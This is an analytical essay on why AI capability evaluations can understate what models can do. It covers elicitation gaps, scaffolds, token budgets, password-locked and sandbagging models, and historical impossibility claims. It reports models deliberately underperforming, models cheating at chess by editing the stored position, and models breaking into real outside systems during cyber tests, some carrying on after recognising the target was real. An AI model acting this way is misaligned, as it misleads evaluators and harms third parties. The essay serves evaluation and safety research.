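The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke discussed several of these errors in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) and divided them into two kinds. He classed Newcomb's as a failure of nerve, in which the expert has all the relevant facts but does not accept the conclusion they support. He counted Comte's and Rutherford's among the failures of imagination, in which the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a crucial fact that is still undiscovered.

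The cases do not divide so neatly. Rutherford knew about neutrons but not about fission, so he lacked one of the two facts he needed. Comte could have read about the dark lines but not about their cause. Kolmogorov needed no new fact, since Karatsuba's trick uses only school algebra, but it would be odd to say he lost his nerve.

Still, the distinction is useful because different things help in each case. Evaluators can guard against a failure of nerve by asking people who build things, as Newcomb could have asked Chanute, and by checking whether the pieces of a method already exist. If a model can do each step of an attack separately, evaluators should worry even if they have not seen it carry out the whole attack. Neither precaution helps much when a method depends on a fact that nobody has discovered. Evaluators can only allow some probability that such a method exists, and Clarke's examples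 do not show how much.

### A proof with a mistaken premise

In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof about quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and smaller particles. The theory usually gives only probabilities for the result of a measurement. Some physicists hoped that each particle had further properties, called hidden variables, that fixed the result in advance. Many physicists believed von Neumann had proved that no theory with hidden variables could match the predictions of quantum mechanics.

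A simple case that John Bell later used shows the flaw. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin in any direction gives +1 or −1. Let A be the spin in one direction and B the spin in a direction at right angles to it. Quantum mechanics also defines a quantity A + B, and measuring it gives +√2 or −√2. Over many measurements, the average of A + B equals the average of A plus the average of B.

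Von Neumann assumed that this rule also held for hidden variables, which would give each electron definite values for all three quantities. But two numbers that are each +1 or −1 add up to 2, 0 or −2, never √2, so no such values are possible under his assumption.

The philosopher Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that von Neumann's assumption was unjustified. Measuring A + B requires a different equipment setup from measuring A or B, so the three values for a single electron need not add up, as long as the averages do. Few physicists noticed her objection. In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that reproduced the predictions of quantum mechanics, developing an idea that Louis de Broglie had presented in 1927, five years before the supposed proof. Bell published his own criticism in 1966. Some later scholars, including Jeffrey Bub, think that von Neumann meant to prove less than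 his readers believed. If so, his readers made the mistake, but physicists still believed for decades that a proof had ruled out hidden-variable theories when it had not.

Unlike a failed search, a proof covers methods nobody has thought of, but only if its premises are true of the real case. People who trust the mathematics may stop checking the premises. Bell did not conclude that such proofs were hopeless, and in 1964 he had published one of his own. It rules out only the hidden-variable theories in which distant events cannot influence each other instantly. The proof has held up, and experiments have confirmed the quantum predictions it depends on.

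### Claims that held

In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion machines or solutions to three ancient geometry problems: constructing a square with the same area as a given circle, doubling the volume of a cube, and dividing any angle into three equal parts, all with only a compass and an unmarked ruler.

The Academy was right about all four problems, but in 1775 it had no proof for any of them. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that nobody could double the cube or trisect every angle with a compass and straightedge, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that nobody could square the circle with them. Physicists worked out the law of conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion, in the 1840s. The Academy's main evidence was a long series of failed attempts. Unlike Kolmogorov, it could point to many people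 who had tried hard, and its members had examined many of the results themselves.

The later proofs explain why no attempt could have worked. Every step with a compass and ruler produces lengths that someone could also calculate by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Lindemann showed, without having to consider any particular construction, that no finite series of these operations can produce π, the number needed to square the circle.

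Newcomb suggested that flight might be impossible in the way that some constructions with a compass and ruler are. The comparison fails because geometers had described everything a compass and ruler could do, while he had considered only a few aircraft designs. The geometric limits also depend on the rules. No method using a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts, but Archimedes knew how to do it with a ruler that has two marks on it.

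### How fast anyone can multiply matrices

Both optimists and pessimists have been wrong about how fast matrices can be multiplied, a problem computer scientists have worked on for more than 50 years. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) in the usual way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, using a trick like Karatsuba's that needs seven products where the usual method needs eight. The lowest possible power of n is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. It cannot be lower than 2, because any method has to produce all n² entries of the answer.

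By 2024, researchers had lowered the best known exponent for matrix multiplication to about 2.371 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). IFLScience reported that most experts expected the true value to be 2, although nobody had a proof. Quanta Magazine wrote in *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) that opinions on the matter came down to "a sense of how the world should be".

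On October 2, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Human mathematicians soon proved the result in other ways. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit method. Three of the mathematicians, Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam, also showed that this kind of argument could not get below 9/4, but left open whether a different kind could.

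On November 24 OpenAI published a second AI-generated proof, which showed that no method for multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4. If one did, people could use it repeatedly to make certain networks that test whether the items in a list are all different smaller than a separate theorem allows. According to Maier, the result also means that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n, not counting additions. For two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices that is 500 million, five times the number of entries in the answer.

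Someone would have been wrong to conclude from the slow progress between 1990 and 2024 that the limit was close to 2.37, or from the whole series of improvements that they would continue to 2. The history supported both guesses, and only a proof about every possible method could settle the question.

According to Quanta Magazine, the 2021 record for matrix multiplication was as far as researchers could go with the method they had relied on for decades. A red team that has exhausted its own approach is in the same position as those researchers were, before anyone knew of a better approach or a final limit. Even the final limit applies only to the number of arithmetic operations. A faster chip can still multiply matrices in less time, just as an attacker can get past a mathematically secure code by measuring how much power a device uses.

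### Recent forecasts about AI

Forecasts about AI have one advantage over famous quotations because people wrote many of them down before anyone knew the answers. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares the previous 18 months of progress with what different groups had expected. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

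Todd's own forecasts were higher than most, and several were still far too low:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| A 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027 | AI solved one in September 2026 |

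In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate for that last achievement was about 2054. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that it would happen soon, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

These were mostly forecasts of when something would happen, and someone who predicts 2054 has not called it impossible. They matter for inability arguments because a developer has to claim that its model will keep failing for as long as it is in use, while people find new ways to use it. Todd argues that such claims can look safer than they are because, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A score of 3% may look far from dangerous, but four doublings would bring it to 48%.

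Forecasts in other collections overestimated AI progress. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks some of the most prominent predictions about AI. By August 2026, it had settled five of them. One had come true and the other four had been too optimistic, including a prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Even in Todd's account, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

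The results differ partly because the collections contain different forecasts. Bold public predictions get attention by being extreme, so many are too optimistic. A panel answering set questions about test scores will include more cautious people. Todd's evidence is better for judging what informed people expected, but it contains fewer independent mistakes than it seems to. Most of the scores rose because AI as a whole had started to improve faster in 2024, so anyone who doubted that this would last got many questions wrong at once.

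### Why the famous cases mislead

Failed claims of impossibility are easier to remember than correct ones, because an eminent expert being proved wrong makes a good story, and there is usually no comparable event when a claim holds. This can greatly distort people's sense of how often such claims fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts have made 1,000 such claims and 50 were wrong. If people remember 40% of the wrong claims and 1% of the right ones, they remember 20 failures and about 10 successes. About two-thirds of the claims they remember were wrong, although the true rate is one in 20.

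People who promote impossible things cite past cases in which something was wrongly called impossible. *Historical Perspective*, a page on a website about an eighteenth-century inventor's alleged perpetual motion wheel, tells the story of Newcomb and the Wright brothers. It adds that the Wrights used principles "completely unknown to Physics at the time", which would make the case more encouraging for inventors of perpetual motion, but their wood, cloth and petrol engine relied on known physics.

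One way to reduce the bias is to take everything that an author called impossible, instead of the one sentence that became famous. Newcomb's two essays contain at least seven claims of this kind:

| Newcomb's claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Nobody can solve the three ancient problems in geometry | Held |
| Explosions will not bring down rain | Held |
| No known material could make a balloon with a vacuum inside | Held so far |
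| Airships will not become ordinary transport for passengers and freight | Mostly held, although they carried passengers for some years |
| No machine made of known materials can carry people long distances | Failed |
| Flying from Boston to New York would be no quicker than going by train | Failed |
| No telescope will show the dark bodies that circle other stars | Failed, since astronomers have photographed some |

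By this count, Newcomb was right about as often as he was wrong. The sample is tiny and still biased, because few people would read him on flight today if he had been right about it. But even for an author famous for a mistake, the single quotation gives a worse impression than the whole text.

A smaller, related bias makes experts look better than they are. Some claims of impossibility are false but have not been publicly refuted, either because nobody has tried or because the people who succeeded kept it secret. A count that treats every unrefuted claim as correct will include these, just as it would have included Kolmogorov's conjecture before 1960.

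Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of impossibility claims. A good one would start with a fixed set of texts, such as every article in a few journals over a decade, and pick out the impossibility claims before checking whether they held up. It would record what each claim was based on, how many people had looked for a method, and whether anyone tried afterwards. The closest work concerns predictions in general. In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu examined well-known futurists' predictions and, as Luu recalls in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, found them generally wrong in both their results and their reasoning. Experts who predict that something will happen are therefore often wrong too, so the failure of past impossibility claims is not a good reason to believe every prediction that something will happen soon.

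Without a count, the famous cases do not supply the starting probability. In the invented example, a perfectly tested search with coverage of 0.5 would lower a starting probability of 5%, the true rate, to 2.6%. The same search would lower a starting probability of about 67%, the rate among the remembered cases, only to about 50%.

A reviewer can compare a developer's claim with these past claims and ask which it most resembles. Newcomb relied on an incomplete list of designs and engines, Rutherford's argument covered only charged particles, and Kolmogorov trusted a search that had hardly taken place. By contrast, the Academy in Paris had seen many serious attempts fail, and Lindemann's proof covered every construction the rules allow.

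Developers could also produce a better starting figure than the one from historical cases. For several years they have been claiming that their models cannot do certain things, and in many cases people kept testing and using those models afterwards. A developer could list every such claim it has made, including forgotten ones, and report how many turned out to be false.

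## When tests draw out less than the model can do

A model can fail a test of something it is able to do. The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model does on a test and how well it can do under better conditions. In ordinary under-elicitation, the evaluators give the model a poor prompt, too few tools, too few attempts or too little computing power. In sandbagging, the model does badly on purpose. In both cases, the evaluators have thought of the task and set it, so researchers can measure the gap by running the same test again under better conditions. They cannot do this for a method that no evaluator has thought of.

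### Better tools and software

By 2023, researchers were already finding large gains in models that had finished their main training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser, telling it to reason step by step, or generating many answers and picking the best. Other researchers had measured these techniques on different benchmarks, so the paper converts each gain into a common unit. If a model trained with an amount of computing C does as well with the technique as a model trained with C′ without it, the gain is C′/C.

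One example in the review is Toolformer, a small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computing. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computing as Toolformer's original training. Most of the techniques in the review improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computing would, and some more than a 20-fold increase would, usually with less than 1% of the computing used in the original training.

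Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments, so they have little confidence in any single figure. Most of the gains applied only to certain tasks. A calculator, for example, helps a model with arithmetic but does not make it as good at everything as a model with 20 times the training. Still, the techniques were cheap enough for many people to apply after a model's release, so Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers keep a "safety buffer" by taking precautions before a model reaches the level they consider hazardous.

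Scaffolding still makes a large difference to some recent models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on tasks that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model worked with three scaffolds: a simple loop of thinking and acting, one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and one that made the model write a plan before it started. On the harder tasks, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds, excluding runs that a software fault had spoiled. If those runs count as failures, the difference is 14 points. The accuracy of GPT-5.5 differed by only 6 points.

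On the harder tasks, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the two more structured scaffolds, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The simple loop also came with a different web browsing tool, so the tools may explain some of the difference. This matters for the study's own question, but not much for an inability argument, since an attacker can change the tools as well as the scaffold.

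METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found much less room for improvement. It measures a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model is expected to complete at a given success rate, such as 50%. In February, METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples. Codex did so for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

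Evaluators who already use a competent scaffold may therefore gain little by switching to another competent one. But Claude Code and Codex are mostly for people who check on the work as it runs, and METR's tasks involved no user. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though no one could reply. The comparison is weaker evidence about what an attacker could achieve with a scaffold built for one job.

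### Larger budgets

Evaluators also limit how many tokens a model can use. The AI Security Institute (AISI) studied the effect of raising this limit in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual. The models could submit up to 999 answers to each task, and when their earlier work grew too long, a summary replaced it. In half of the runs, the models were told whether each answer was right.

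| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
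| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The small gains on the two software benchmarks are less surprising given that their usual token budgets were already large and the new ones were less than twice as big. On HealthBench, however, the models had about 600 times their usual number of tokens and hardly improved. A lack of computing is therefore not always what limits a model's performance, though McFadyen and colleagues warn that a different set-up might still have produced larger gains.

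On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly added 25.2 points when they were told whether they were right, but only 9.3 points when they weren't told. This suggests that the size of the elicitation gap depends on the harm. Someone breaking into a computer network often finds out immediately whether an attempt worked, while someone trying to grow a dangerous virus may wait weeks for a result, or misread it. A test without feedback could therefore badly understate how much a model can help someone break into a network.

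Cyberattack tasks also show some of the clearest gains AISI has found from larger budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on AISI's cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance on two simulated networks also rose with the budget without reaching a plateau.

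An attacker could easily afford such budgets. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Evaluators spend much more because they have to run many tasks several times on each model, but an attacker may need only one success.

A fixed token budget affects long tasks the most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that a task a person could finish in a minute takes an AI agent thousands of tokens, while an hour's work takes millions and a week's work billions. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Evaluators who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded only failures, and repeating the test would not have helped, because more runs make a success more likely only if each run has some chance of succeeding.

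The effect is large enough to change a safety decision. AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. For the best current models, the estimate rises from about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones, so a developer that measured the gap on last year's model and assumed the same gap this year would probably underestimate it.

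### What company reports left out

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, June 2025) included the elicitation gap in a wider criticism of safety claims in reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies usually did not explain why their results showed that a model was safe, even when the model had scored well on the tests. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI said only that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices with known biological threats. It did not say what result would have led it to conclude that they already could.

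Stein-Perlman also gave examples of tests that had drawn out too little:

- Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR had already got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks.
- Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company allowed for several attempts.
- Meta's score on the buffer-overflow test described earlier was 5%, which other researchers raised to 100%.

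The Anthropic example is the most informative. Its newer model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24, so the gap between the two testers' scores was ten times the gap between the two models' scores. Anthropic did say in its report that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's. If the set-ups differed in some reasonable way, poor elicitation may not explain the whole gap between the testers, but Stein-Perlman replies that Anthropic should then have explained how the set-ups differed.

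Stein-Perlman admits to cherry-picking the examples because the companies published too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that large gaps occur but not how common they are. One reader objected that the tests also overstated the models' abilities by leaving out the long-term memory and learning on the job that real projects require. That may be true, but a developer can't assume that the two errors cancel out, because the size of each is unknown.

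Some of the criticism has since become less relevant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so OpenAI now relies on safeguards in those areas. But it also reports that none of them reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement, a claim of inability that needs good elicitation to support it. Outsiders may also struggle to check such claims. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard and found areas where the companies disclosed little.

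### Models that hide what they can do

More tools and tokens may not help if a model is holding back. Researchers have few natural examples of hidden abilities to study, and even with one they would not know how much ability was hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore made their own examples in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to perform at full ability when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and measured their success against how well each model did with it.

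For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, though a multiple-choice test needed a few hundred. Demonstrations of one kind of problem often restored performance on other kinds that the researchers had also locked, sometimes even when those had a different password.

Poor demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well. The locked model outperformed the weaker model but often remained far below its own best, however many demonstrations it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from some of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

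The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability, but it did badly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating one that almost never got an answer right, because there were too few correct answers to reinforce. Evaluators could face the same difficulty if a model pretends to be hopeless at a dangerous task that no human expert can demonstrate.

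Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models had hidden abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could find out for themselves. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests, and the other three were honest, though some had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, because it missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than random guessing would get on average.

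In the same experiment, training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a developer making an inability argument doesn't need to know why a model improved. If the training reliably removes sandbagging and the model still fails afterward, the developer can use that result without deciding whether the model was honest before.

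The second condition is harder to meet. Both experiments used models that researchers had trained to underperform. A model that underperformed strategically without such training might be easier to catch, because it might write out its reasoning, or harder, because it might adapt to the testers' methods. Taylor and colleagues do not give a detection rate because they had only ten models, including those from a trial game, and one team of testers.

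### Standing in for the opponent

Testers cannot try everything an opponent might try, so they need another reason to think the opponent would fail if they did. Joshua Clymer offers one in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*. In a test, the developer replaces each untrusted person or model with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. If the stand-in tries hard and fails, the real opponent should fail too.

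When the opponent is a person, the developer can compare labour and skills to support the claim that its red team can draw out at least as much from the model as the opponent could. In Clymer's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors has more people than the likely number of lone terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled. The argument would be much weaker against a government with thousands of trained staff. The developer also has to allow for progress, because people will publish better scaffolds and training methods, and no red team can match the whole research community. But the red team can read the same publications as the terrorists and repeat its tests as methods improve. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer can respond, provided nobody has stolen the weights or made them public.

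The stand-in for the model itself is another version of the model, trained to perform the dangerous task as well as it can. The developer has to show that this version does at least as well as the original would if it were really trying. Comparing staff numbers or years of experience can't show this, so the developer needs reasons to believe that any sandbagging would also occur in the training tasks, that the training would penalise it, and that the penalty would remove it.

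Each of these can fail. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. One of the test tasks is to collude secretly with another copy of the model. If the model holds back only on collusion, training on the first five tasks never corrects this, and the model fails the collusion test just as an incapable one would.

A developer could instead argue that the model is not sandbagging. Clymer suggests checking whether the model can think of sandbagging as a strategy, whether its scores have fallen below the trend from earlier models, and whether it does unexpectedly badly on easy tasks. When he wrote, he thought that models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues cited evidence that leading models could already recognise tests, imitate weaker systems and, in artificial scenarios, scheme to achieve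 their goals. They still thought that basic monitoring would probably catch current models if they sandbagged, but that doesn't show that the models are unable to sandbag.

Even at full effort, a model may do worse when it copies people. On RE-Bench, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. They make many quick attempts and keep what works, which suits a system that is fast and doesn't tire. If evaluators trained a model on records of an expert who thinks for an hour between checks, it might learn to work at that pace without gaining the expert's judgement. The voting method that completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi is also poorly suited to people.

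The approach that Clymer and colleagues preferred in *Safety Cases* trains the model on records of red-team members doing the task, but those records leave out the model's best method if it is one that no person would use.

Reinforcement learning could discover such a method by trial and error, because it rewards results and doesn't require the model to copy anyone. But there may be too many possibilities to search. For example, a model could hide a message in ordinary text in countless ways, and people may not guess which ones it is good at. A sandbagging model might also avoid trying its best methods during training, so that training never reinforces them. Still, human testers can spend a week demonstrating something that an agent does in five minutes, so for now their demonstrations may often be good enough.

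### What a measured gap says about unlisted routes

In the formula for a failed search, e is the probability that the tests reveal a working route that the evaluators had thought of. Measured gaps are direct evidence about e. With its original set-up, the buffer-overflow test revealed 5% of what better scaffolding and repeated attempts later drew out of the same model. If e were 0.05 for a dangerous ability, with a starting probability of 20% and coverage of 0.9, a failed search would lower the probability of a working route only to about 19%, compared with 4.5% in the earlier example, where e was 0.9. An average over many tasks is only a rough guide to one particular route, but a failed search using a test with a gap that large is not much evidence that the model lacks the ability.

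A measured gap is a lower bound, because someone may later draw out more. METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the abilities of OpenAI's o1-preview, even though the model had done no better in its tests than the best public model it had already evaluated. Evaluators can get some idea of how much more they could draw out by watching how results change as they put in more effort. A forecast of what attackers could add in a year is reasonable if each new scaffold or larger budget adds less than the one before, but not if a new method occasionally doubles the score. METR's comparison of scaffolds looks like the first case, and AISI's results on cyber tasks look more like the second, since the scores were still rising when the tests stopped.

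Even if evaluators drew out everything a model can do on their tests, the tests could still miss some threats. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, calls the shortage of good tests the "evals gap". It argues that existing tests cover only a few of the possible threats in each area. Building one good set of tests can take a small research team several months, and the number of tests needed grows as models become able to do more.

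Apollo compares the problem to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Developers look for jailbreaks before release, but users still find new ones within hours or days. This is evidence that a capable team can miss methods even when it looks for them. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem for serious harms, since far more people enjoy breaking a chatbot's rules than want to build a weapon.

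Apollo thinks that money, people and time could close the evals gap. One reader asked why anyone should believe that adequate tests are possible even in principle. The reply was that tests will never give a strict guarantee, but researchers might forecast a range, such as what a determined group with $1 million could get out of a model over four years. Such a forecast would project results on known tasks into the future, but it would not cover harms for which nobody has written a test.

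Better elicitation can still tell evaluators something about coverage if it leads a model to succeed in a way they did not expect. In a June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. According to a July article in eWeek (2026), the time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, which is beyond the range where METR trusts its test. Some ways of cheating, such as finding the answer key, work only on a test, but others might work just as well in a real attack, where the test's rules do not apply. Evaluators who sort the cases into these two groups and note which methods they had foreseen would learn something about their coverage that a single score does not show.

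Sandbagging is harder to deal with on tasks that nobody has listed. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations of one task often unlocked a model's abilities on others. But when Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models on tasks where the models were not holding back, the training did not bring out the hidden abilities. The method that worked required a correct demonstration of the sandbagged task itself, which nobody can write for a task they have not thought of.

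## Abilities and methods discovered after the assessment

When people discover a method only after an assessment, it may have been new to everyone, or familiar to experts but not listed for that test. The evaluators may also have missed it because they held a false belief about the test environment, such as thinking that a computer was offline when it had a working internet connection. Evaluators can correct such beliefs by checking their equipment, and a wider group of experts can add familiar methods to the list. Neither remedy helps with a method that no expert could have imagined.

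### A circuit that picked up the radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to make an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. The target was 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, which stores and releases charge. Layzell provided only ten transistors and left the design to an evolutionary algorithm, a program that tries many circuits, keeps and recombines those that score best, and repeats. A board of programmable switches turned each design into a real circuit, and a computer measured its output. Because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, Layzell also gave points for a strong output, even if it was only noise.

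Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target rate. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They seem to have amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and the signals stayed stable enough during the two milliseconds when the equipment sampled the output.

Engineers had been building radios for about a century, so the method was familiar. Nobody listed it because everyone wrongly assumed that the nearby computers were not part of the experiment. Other circuits also depended on the laboratory. Some stopped working when somebody unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, and others when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

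Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not, in practice, have produced anything like the radio, because experimenters simulate only the parts of the world they think are relevant. This also limits AI tests on simulated computer networks, where a model cannot use any method that depends on something the evaluators left out.

The ten oscillators that did what Layzell wanted are stranger than the radio. Even with the circuits available to examine, Bird and Layzell struggled to establish exactly how they worked. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit did not oscillate. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the rate of oscillation by as much as 30%. The algorithm had no built-in knowledge of electronics, so these circuits support Arbital's point that a system can be less competent than people overall and still search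 where they would not look.

### Asking a model to show its working

For some time after GPT-3 came out in 2020, people usually tested such models on arithmetic word problems by showing them a few questions with answers and then asking a new question. The models did badly. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models did much better if the examples also included the steps leading to each answer. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to each question, with no examples, raised one OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7% without any retraining.

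Asking a language model to write out its working was new, but teachers already asked pupils to do this, so an evaluator in 2020 could have thought of it without any discovery in computer science. But an evaluator who kept repeating the usual prompt could not have measured the elicitation gap until somebody found a better prompt.

### Winning at chess by changing the board

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, told language models to win against a chess engine they had almost no chance of beating fairly. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game, and some altered the stored position so that the engine was losing. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 often tried to cheat without encouragement. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told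 them that normal play would not work.

Someone who concluded from chess ratings that these models could not beat the engine would have been wrong about the result, despite judging their chess skill correctly. The method was hardly new, since Arbital's list of ways to win a real game of chess already included switching the pieces while the opponent looks away. It also surprised Palisade's researchers less than it would have surprised someone using the game to measure chess skill, because they had set up the game to study "specification gaming", which means satisfying the wording of a goal in a way that its author did not intend.

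### Models that evaluators believed were offline

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic responded by searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic found a fourth in August.

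All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag challenges built by the security company Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden text.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
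| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Argued that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

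Anthropic reported that in the first three incidents it found, the models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no complex software flaws. Google, Meta and OpenAI models also reached real systems during tests that summer. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of the break-ins by the four companies' models used basic techniques.

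The main surprise was therefore that the models were not offline, rather than how skilled they were. These tests exist to measure how well a model can break into computers, and any security expert would have listed the methods the models used. The false belief that the models were offline supported a control argument, that they could not reach anything outside the test, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked that belief well enough.

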